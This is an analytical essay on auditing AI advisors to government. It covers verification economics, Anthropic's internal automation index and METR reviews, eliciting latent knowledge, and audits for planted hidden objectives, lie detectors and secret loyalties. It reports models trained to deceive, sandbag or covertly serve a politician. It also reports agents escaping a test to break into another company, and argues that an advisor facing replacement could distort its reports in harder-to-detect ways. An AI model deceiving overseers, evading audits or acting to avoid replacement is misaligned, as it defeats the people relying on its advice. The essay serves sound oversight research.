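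The auditors need to draw up the list of assumptions themselves, because a distortion in the list would do the most damage. Asking the advisor for it would be quicker, and an honest advisor might well produce a better one. But if the advisor left out the delivery date, all 50 checks would go to other assumptions. It could also include the delivery date with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4. The test would then correctly find that nothing in that range reverses the choice, because the reversal comes at 0.5. The auditors therefore need the plan model itself and ranges from a source other than the advisor, such as the factory's other customers. They can still read the advisor's list, and it would be worth asking about any decisive assumption that they found and the advisor left out.

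Varying the numbers in a model can't reveal what the model leaves out. The auditors could have tried every value for the thousand assumptions without discovering the option of patching the old grid or the news about the port. To find omissions like these, they have to talk to people who have never seen the plan.

### When a check pays

If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the true probability of delay is 0.6, and the backbone would then cost 1.2 billion more than the regional grids, finding out before she signs is worth 120 million, a tenth of the difference. A few analysts could check the figure for far less. Checking an assumption that could not affect her choice is worth nothing for this decision, however wrong the assumption is.

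Checking may also be worthwhile because it affects what people report. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied a borrower who knows how much his project earned and a lender who can find out only by paying for an audit. If the lender never audited, the borrower would always report low earnings. Townsend showed that, if audits are not random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims he can't pay it. The sum has to be fixed because a borrower who could choose among several unaudited reports would choose the one with the smallest payment.

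The leader can use the same reasoning if she knows which way the advisor leans. If its objective favours the backbone, a report that late delivery is likely goes against that objective and hardly needs checking, so she can use her auditors on reports that delivery will be on time. If she doesn't know, she has to check both kinds of report.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied a leader who can't use money to reward or punish anyone. Suppose a country has one spare transformer, which could go to the north or the south. It is worth between 0 and 10 million to the country in either place, with every value equally likely. Each region's advisor knows the value there and wants the transformer whatever that value is. Checking one advisor's claim costs 1 million.

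Under the best rule, the leader chooses a favourite in advance, for example the north. If the south claims 4.47 million or less, the north gets the transformer without a check. If the south claims more, the leader checks the larger of the two claims and gives that region the transformer if the claim is true. Neither region can gain by exaggerating, because the check would expose it. The leader checks only 55% of the time. After paying for the checks, she gets 5.96 million on average, compared with 5.67 million if she always checked the larger claim and 5 million if she never checked.

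Both papers assume that a check reveals the truth, but checking the 0.3 would only give the leader a better estimate. They also assume that she will carry out the checks she has announced. If the threat of checks keeps every report honest, each check looks like a waste of money afterwards, and a finance minister may well propose cancelling the next one. A fixed audit budget set by law would make the threat more believable.

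### Whether the threat works on an AI advisor

How often the leader has to check depends on how much the advisor loses if she catches it distorting a report. Suppose a distortion advances the advisor's objective by *G* if nobody notices, and sets it back by *L* if the leader catches it. If she checks with probability *π*, the advisor's average gain from distorting is (1 − *π*)*G* − *πL*, which is negative when *π* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, checking just over one report in ten is enough. If *L* is zero, she has to check every report to remove the gain. That is why the leader in Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's model, who has no penalty beyond withholding the reward, always checks a claim before she rewards it.

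A human official who loses his job loses his salary and reputation. An AI advisor has neither, so *L* would have to come from retraining or replacement, which might work for some systems. Suppose the advisor's objective is to get the backbone built, and its replacement would recommend the regional grids. Being replaced would then make the backbone less likely to be built, so an advisor capable of this reasoning would have a motive to avoid getting caught. It could do that by reporting honestly or by distorting its reports in ways that are harder to find.

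The prospect of replacement may have no effect on other systems, because their output doesn't depend on what happens to them later. Checks could still make such a system more honest if developers used them during training, so that it scored better when its reports passed an audit. The improvement would then come from training that took place before the leader made any threat. But Lang and colleagues' analysis suggests that such training would favour whatever errors the checks missed.

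A threat could even make reports worse. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the threat of replacement was one of the inducements to misreport. That threat was to punish failure, not dishonesty, so the results don't show that threatening to audit an advisor would backfire. But they do suggest that any penalty should be for concealing an error, not for admitting one.

She may also be unable to carry out the threat. If the advisor holds the only plan model, replacing the advisor halfway through construction could do more harm than the distortion did. Keeping a usable copy of the model outside the advisor would make replacement easier and help with the audit.

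Officials could measure the effect of the threat fairly easily by giving copies of the advisor the same task, telling some that nobody will check the report and others that somebody certainly will, and comparing the results. Until someone has run this test on the system in question, the leader would be wise to assume that *L* is zero and have the auditors check every assumption that could reverse the decision. This is feasible if there are only about ten. The checks will also find honest mistakes, which no threat could prevent.

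### What independence requires

All of this assumes that the auditors' findings do not depend on the advisor. Auditors need separate data, because if they work from the same shipping records, they will repeat any fault in those records. The treasury's copy of the 0.3 is the extreme case. Auditors also need separate tools, because if they run their tests on the advisor's software, an error in its cost formula will appear in both sets of results. An AI auditor built from the same model as the advisor may also share its mistakes.

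Auditors' independence depends on who chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, and on who decides what they may see and publish. Congress's auditors were independent of the Pentagon in most of these ways, but the Pentagon controlled what they saw of the nuclear war plan.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Governments have little other evidence on this subject. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies voluntarily release.

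The scale came from Epoch AI, a research organisation outside the company, which had listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each, from 0 to 5. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, where the AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is involved.

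IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company extracted about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff and systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. On these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

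These figures may well be right, but only the scale was independent. Anthropic supplied the data and ran the exercise, and its models did the investigating and the rating. If Claude tends to overstate or understate its part in a project, a second Claude model may do the same. It isn't clear which error would benefit Anthropic, since a high figure would advertise Claude and a low one might calm regulators.

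Human raters would not necessarily be better. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026). Fifteen thousand tasks in 542 categories are a real improvement in size and detail, but the system under study did the rating.

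METR, an outside group, did examine Anthropic's research that autumn, but its purpose was to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Over 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and it estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

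That estimate does not confirm the 26%, but the two can be roughly compared. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, which is well short of double. Both figures could still be right, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, and because progress on benchmarks is not the same as speed of work. But in that case the 26% is a poor guide to how much Claude speeds things up.

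METR meets the conditions of independence better than the index does, though not fully. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic invited the researchers, supplied the data, and had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

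Still, METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. It reviewed the company's August risk report at the same time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

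The question of who chooses what people see also arises in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor examines every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. If the sorting is wrong, they may not find out. With little extra work, people could look for what the sorting misses by reading another 50 transcripts a week, drawn at random from all of them.

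Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures such as these. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from this plan. With this access, the evaluators could draw 200 of the 15,000 tasks themselves and rate them from the original records, without using Claude. If the index simply counts tasks, their estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 15%. They would also need the right to publish the result if it was 15%.

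## Auditing the advisor

An auditor with the shipping records can discover that the 0.3 is wrong. It is harder to discover whether the advisor had itself calculated 0.6 and, if so, what it aimed to achieve by reporting 0.3. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the advisor by questioning it, studying how its developers trained it, or measuring what happens inside it as it answers.

### The diamond in the vault

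Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use a story about a vault to explain the basic difficulty. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's machinery in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it on its pedestal, so the owner couldn't tell from the video that it was gone.

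To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the system has to take the tampering into account. Its calculations therefore contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video doesn't show it. Similarly, the advisor's calculations might reflect power cuts that the leader's progress reports leave out.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an added part of the system that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The trainers ask about simple cases where they know what happened, reward correct answers, and hope that the reporter will also be correct in cases they can't judge. This could work if training produces what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, a reporter that puts the system's existing picture of events into words. They find it plausible that this is the most natural way to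 answer. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the trainers know the right answers to all 10,000 training questions. Both reporters score 100%, because in these cases what a person would believe is also true. The reporters would differ only on a video that fools people, which the trainers can't label correctly because it would fool them too. If the trainers made predictable mistakes on 100 of the questions, the human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and still score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99%, so training would favour the wrong reporter.

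More cameras would help. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor at once. They reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. A leader could reasonably settle for a method that usually works, but she would need to know how often it fails.

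In 2021 the Alignment Research Center was optimistic about making significant progress within a year on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. One proposal described in its *ELK prize results* uses two situations that look identical on camera, one with a diamond safe and one with it stolen. A reporter, the model trained to answer questions about what the AI knows, has to give the same answer in both if it only says what a human watching the camera would believe. The proposal therefore rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. However, a reporter could earn this reward by imitating human beliefs most of the time and letting its answers vary with some irrelevant detail of the AI's calculations.

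The general problem still seems to be open. Researchers have since built practical tools that uncover some of what some models conceal, and tests that measure how often those tools fail.

### Finding a planted objective

One way to test auditors is to give them a model with a secret that somebody else planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal this objective. Teams with different kinds of access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective.

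According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it messages did not. One successful method used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in case it had learned to keep the secret only when answering as the assistant.

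This is encouraging for auditors who have full access, but it concerns a single model, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country's interests, and was further trained not to confess. At the end of each investigation, the auditor, another AI model, made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

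The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a third model to write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little this time. Some tools turned up relevant evidence, but the auditor overlooked it or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The auditor's success also varied greatly between behaviours. Using only chat, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. It found this habit 41 times when it also had records of longer automated conversations. Deference to users is close to sycophancy, so it is one of the behaviours the leader should most want to find.

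Even a 58% success rate would leave considerable doubt about an advisor that passed. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that her advisor has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should reduce her estimate to about 4.5%. In practice, the auditor would raise some false alarms, and Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates do not measure these because every model they audited had a hidden behaviour.

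### Training models to describe themselves

An audit would be much easier if the advisor could reliably describe its own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to train models to do this in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of copies of a model and planted a known behaviour in each. One copy, for example, might give advice on car repairs that plays down safety problems. They then trained a single small add-on, the introspection adapter, to make any copy it was attached to describe its own behaviour when asked. They also attached it to models with behaviours that were not in its training.

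On Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models, an auditor with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, a modest gain over the 53% for the next best tool tested. The adapter's main weakness is false alarms, since models often report behaviours that come from the adapter's training and not from their own. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), two models that sandbagged described something like it in 33% of their answers with the adapter, but models with quite different hidden behaviours also did so in about 16% of theirs. Auditors would therefore need many answers, and a comparison with models known not to have the behaviour, before concluding that the leader's advisor has it.

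Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit. The adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours that served the hidden objective, compared with two without it, but the model never stated the objective. An audit of the leader's advisor could similarly reveal that the advisor underestimates delivery times and overestimates the cost of land in the regions, without revealing that both errors favour the backbone. People might make that connection themselves once they had a list of the errors.

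The adapter, like the reporter for the vault, is trained on cases where somebody already knows the answer, and its value depends on how well it works when nobody does. Larger models did better in Shenoy and colleagues' tests, which is some reason for optimism.

### Lie detectors

A lie detector for an AI model is meant to detect whether a statement contradicts what the model "believes", in the same limited sense that the vault system knows about the theft. Many detectors use a probe, a small program that learns to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four language models that sometimes lied because of their instructions. They measured performance as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

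With full access and plenty of examples, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on. They averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who seemed dangerous, and more training examples often lowered that score. The probes had probably learned features of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general, so an auditor who tested them only on that kind would be much too confident in them.

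Access to a model's internal activity helped here too, and one layer provided almost all of the benefit. Probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 after 100 examples, slightly better than the 0.90 that probes without access reached after 3,000. A company that refuses to hand over a whole model could therefore still help auditors by sharing the activity of one layer.

Lie detectors do worse on models that learned to lie in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that followed from instructions, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The best of the three worked by asking the model "did you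 lie in the last message?" and examining its internal activity as it answered.

A detector that caught 65% of lies and cleared 65% of honest statements would have a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If five of the advisor's 100 statements were lies, it would flag about three of the lies and 33 of the honest statements. The leader's staff could use the detector to choose what to check first, but could not conclude from a flag that the advisor had lied.

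A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It did well partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and their written reasoning does not always show how they reach their answers.

### Why known lies are scarce

Cooney and colleagues selected lies this way because it is hard to obtain statements that are certainly lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have learned to represent the sky as green, or to produce the sentence automatically. The researchers surveyed seven families of models built for such experiments and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted.

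One of their own models gives a clearer case. They trained it to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is evidence that the model held the belief it denied. But researchers need some way to detect a belief to show that the model holds it, and that is also what they want the lie detector to do. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that already show up somewhere in the model's behavior, and the lies that worry people most may not show up at all.

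In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) list other ways to mislabel an example as deception. A model may give a false answer because some cue triggers it, much as a stick insect fools birds without trying to make them believe anything. A model instructed to deceive may be playing a role. A prompt may change what the model treats as true, so that its answer is false but sincere.

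The leader might not care about these distinctions, because a reflex that lowers the reported chance of delay to 0.3 misleads her as much as a scheme would. But ordinary testing can reveal a reflex, and developers can then train the model differently. A system that strategically deceives its testers might behave well in those tests. A lie detector would therefore be most valuable for strategic deception, which also has the fewest known examples.

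Cooney and colleagues still think lie detectors could be useful alongside other methods. All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies followed from instructions. But the detectors can't yet support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the advisor has no hidden aim of favouring the backbone.

### Secret loyalties

The concealed aim may be to serve somebody else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought discuss this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. According to Lamerton and Roger, the Forethought report treats secret loyalties to the heads of institutions as a key risk factor for coups. A head of government could therefore benefit from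 systems that secretly served her against the public, but she could also be the victim if her advisor served a minister, a foreign state or the company that makes the transformers.

Lamerton and Roger built small models of this kind. When a user expressed extreme views whose consequences would help a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician would have benefited.

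Auditors who could only exchange text with the models found almost nothing. Five methods of questioning never succeeded when the auditors did not know whom the model served, even if they knew what circumstances triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate was 17%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the pattern was the same in every model.

An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary with every plausible trigger. With 50 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 100,000 conversations. A government might be able to afford that, but the search would fail if the right beneficiary or trigger were missing from the lists. The auditor would also need to run the same conversations with ordinary models, since these sometimes gave answers that looked loyal by chance.

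Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven that got the highest rating for concern were among them. When one in 32 did, the figure was one of three, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But these conversations encouraged political violence and were easy to recognise as alarming. Conversations that taught an advisor to prefer one kind of transformer would look much more innocent. (Buying advice from several providers might limit the damage from a loyalty that nobody found.)

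### Who has promised to audit

Auditors therefore need a lot from the company that built the advisor, including the advisor's training data and some view of the model's internal activity. Companies have usually offered much less. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

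In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Evaluators told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave outside testing, so a company that kept its pledge might still miss a serious problem.

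Some companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late for risks that arise during development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the argument is consistent with Lamerton and Roger's finding that a model's hidden loyalty could be detected in its training data when conversation did not reveal it.

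Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which weakens its claim to independence. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

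Laws in New York City, California and the European Union require some audits or related assessments of AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, proposes audits for the companies that build the most advanced systems. Existing laws can be narrow. For example, California's requires these companies to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition of such incidents did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

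None of these promises and proposals specifically addresses the advice that AI systems give to leaders. The closest is probably Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' claims that their systems will not covertly subvert them. A head of government would benefit from such an evaluation, because a model that deceived its developers might well deceive her too. But the evaluation could miss an advisor that was loyal to its developer.

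An audit could also examine the wrong version of the system. Lamerton and Roger created their loyal models by further training ordinary models that anyone can download, and an audit of the originals would have found no loyalty. If a contractor adapted a commercial model to plan the electricity grid, the leader would need an audit of the adapted version, including the contractor's training data and the instructions her own officials had added. She would probably have to write the auditors' access into the contract before the advisor started work.

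## Asking several advisors

An auditor can miss an advisor's hidden aim, so the leader may also want a second opinion. Eisenhower and Kennedy learned much of what they knew about the nuclear war plan from people outside the staff that wrote it. With AI, the leader could ask ten other systems about the grid plan in an afternoon. She might learn a lot or nothing, depending on how much they differ from the first advisor.

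### Gemini's answers to South Korea's politicians

In October 2026, South Korea's politicians showed how easily one advisor can look like several. President Lee Jae Myung had let the head of a new agency for investigating serious crimes attend a Cabinet meeting. His opponents objected that the agency might one day have to investigate people in the room. Lee replied in an X post titled "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* reports that Gemini's answer supported him, on the grounds that the law places the agency under the president's authority.

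His opponents then asked Gemini too. One got a warning that attendance could make the agency look less independent, and another told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer had described regular attendance as inappropriate. The main opposition leader asked about Lee's criminal trials, which have been suspended since he took office, and said the answer was that of course they should resume. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question" and published an answer of her own that supported her side. According to Segye Ilbo, her colleague Park Soo-young said Gemini is well known for giving people the answer they want if they press it.

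Some of these answers are compatible. For example, the law can put an agency under the president, and his meetings with its chief can still make it look less independent. But if Gemini tends to support whatever view the question suggests, a leader who collected a hundred such answers would learn only what the people asking had wanted to hear.

Lee's office said he had used Gemini only to check facts about the law, which is fairly safe because anyone can look up the statute. But whether the agency's head should attend is a matter of judgement, and for that Lee needed advisors who might disagree with him. Before taking office, he had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. One opposition politician asked where the aides had gone, and whether only the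 president and a chat window were left.

### Mistakes that advisors share

Asking different models should work better than asking one model repeatedly, but different models may still make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three advisors misses a distortion in the grid plan 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers one distortion in five, perhaps because they all learned about transformers from the same trade press. All of them miss those distortions. To miss 30% overall, each must miss 12.5% of the others, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all three miss a distortion is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%. This is called correlated error, and adding more advisors of the same kind hardly reduces it:

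| Number of advisors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% |

The leader would do much better to add an advisor who makes different mistakes, even one who makes more of them. A retired engineer who misses half of all distortions, but whose mistakes are independent of the AI systems' mistakes, would cut the figure for three advisors from 20% to 10%, while seven more AI systems would leave it at 20%.

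AI models seem to share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.) Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, so a leader who asks one AI system to review a similar system's plan may get too favourable a review.

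These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show how often models would overlook the same flaw in a plan for an electricity grid. The leader could measure that by planting flaws in old plans and counting how often all her advisors miss the same one.

### Advisors with opposing interests

Advisors can also have different goals. An advisor that favoured the backbone could hide the shipping institute's high estimate of the risk of delay, because the leader didn't know whether the institute had written a report.

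A second advisor that has the same documents and favours the regional grids would show her the high estimates. One or the other would show her the institute's report whenever it existed, so if neither did, she could safely conclude that there was no report. She would not need to know which advisor favoured which design.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study competition between parties who can withhold evidence but not forge it. A decision-maker who reasons well and knows both the parties' interests and what evidence might exist may not need the competition, because she can assume that any missing evidence is unfavorable to the party who could have provided it. If she lacks that knowledge, competition protects her when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general.

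Two advisors can oppose each other on one question and agree on another. Suppose one gains from the backbone and the other from the regional grids. They will expose the flaws in each other's designs, but neither will mention that the leader could patch the old grid and wait five years, because both gain if the country builds something. Their vigorous dispute might even reassure her that she had heard everything.

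A leader may also do better with two partisan advisors than with one neutral one. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers investigators whom an organisation can reward only according to the decision it makes. If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the decision may be the same as if he had found nothing, so he has little reason to look for both. An advocate for one side gains from each piece of evidence he finds for it. An AI advisor doesn't get bored with searching, but its training may have rewarded it for clear recommendations. Asking one system for the best case for the backbone and another for the best case against it could turn up facts that a single request for a balanced view would not.

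Opposing interests also help when the leader can't verify anything. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn about a single quantity, such as how much backup power the country needs. She never benefits from consulting both if both want her to buy too much, but she always does if one wants her to buy too much and the other too little. Even then, she doesn't learn everything from one round of advice, but she may learn everything if the experts can reply to each other.

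### Asking each advisor the right question

The leader can do better still when the decision involves more than one quantity. Suppose she must decide how much backup power to buy for the north and for the south, and two advisors both know what each region needs. Advisor A wants her to buy one gigawatt more than each region needs. Advisor B wants her to buy one gigawatt more than the north needs and one gigawatt less than the south needs.

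Either advisor would mislead her about what a single region needs, so she should ask A only how much more the north needs than the south, and B only for the total. A wants to raise both numbers equally, so it gains nothing by misstating the difference. B wants to move power from south to north, so it gains nothing by misstating the total. If A answers 2 gigawatts and B answers 8, she knows that the north needs 5 and the south needs 3.

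*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that this is possible in general, however biased the advisors are, provided their biases point in different directions. If B wanted two gigawatts too much for each region, it would have the same bias as A, only stronger, and the method would fail. Battaglini's 1999 draft uses the 1977 American debate over the Clean Air Act as an example. Environmental groups gave Congress detailed evidence about health and almost ignored jobs, while opponents of stricter rules talked almost entirely about jobs. Congress could learn about both health and jobs by listening to each side on its own subject.

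The result depends on the strong assumptions that both advisors know the facts and that the leader knows the direction of each one's bias. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) cites later theory in which full honesty breaks down if the advisors observe the facts with certain kinds of error, and becomes much harder to achieve if the possible amounts have limits.

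Lai and colleagues also tested a simplified version in the laboratory. Two people knew which of four situations had occurred and advised a third who didn't. The third person identified the situation more often with two advisors than with one. The advisors also followed the honest strategy much more often when each could comment on only one aspect of the situation. In a similar experiment by Vespa and Wilson, with a larger range of possible situations, advisors usually exaggerated and revealed only part of what they knew. So the leader should probably ask each advisor a narrow question and ignore whatever else it volunteers. She would first need some idea of what each advisor wants, which is difficult to find out about an AI system.

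### When a second advisor makes the first less honest

A second advisor can also do harm. In Migrow, Park and Squintani's *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025), a leader has rough evidence of her own and can consult one or two advisors, who each have another piece. Suppose again that the country needs between 0 and 10 gigawatts of backup power. If she believes her only advisor, a false report moves her purchase by 2.5 gigawatts. With two equally informed advisors, a false report from one moves it by only 2, because her decision depends less on each.

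Consulting a second advisor can make the first one dishonest. Suppose the first advisor wants her to buy 1.1 gigawatts more than the country needs. If it reports honestly, she buys 1.1 gigawatts less than it would like. If it exaggerates when it is her only advisor, she buys 1.4 more than it would like, so it does better to be honest. If it exaggerates when there is a second advisor, she buys only 0.9 more than it would like, so it does better to lie.

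The leader may therefore have to choose between an advisor who is politically close to her and one who knows more but is more biased. According to Migrow and colleagues, she should consult both while the better-informed advisor's bias is small and advice is easy to get. If that bias grows, she should first drop the advisor who is closer to her, to keep the better-informed one honest. She should drop the better-informed advisor and bring back the other only if the bias grows further. They cite Barack Obama's decision to keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, as an example of a new leader putting expertise first.

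She loses little accuracy by choosing one advisor instead of two. Her typical error is 2.4 gigawatts with no advisor, 2.0 with one honest and well-informed advisor, and 1.8 with two. In an earlier version of the paper, Park and Squintani (2024) add that if she hands over the decision, it should go to someone whose views lie between hers and the other advisor's, because that person may get honest answers where she can't.

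All this applies only to advisors that work out how much influence a report will have.

### Multiple advocacy

Governments have tried to organise disagreement among advisors. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents turn the rivalries among their departments into a structured debate. The president must make sure somebody argues for each option worth considering, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision. George identified nine such faults in American decisions about whether to intervene or escalate abroad.

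A senior official, the custodian, runs the process. George insisted that the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions. An official who wanted a particular outcome would find it hard to give its opponents a fair hearing.

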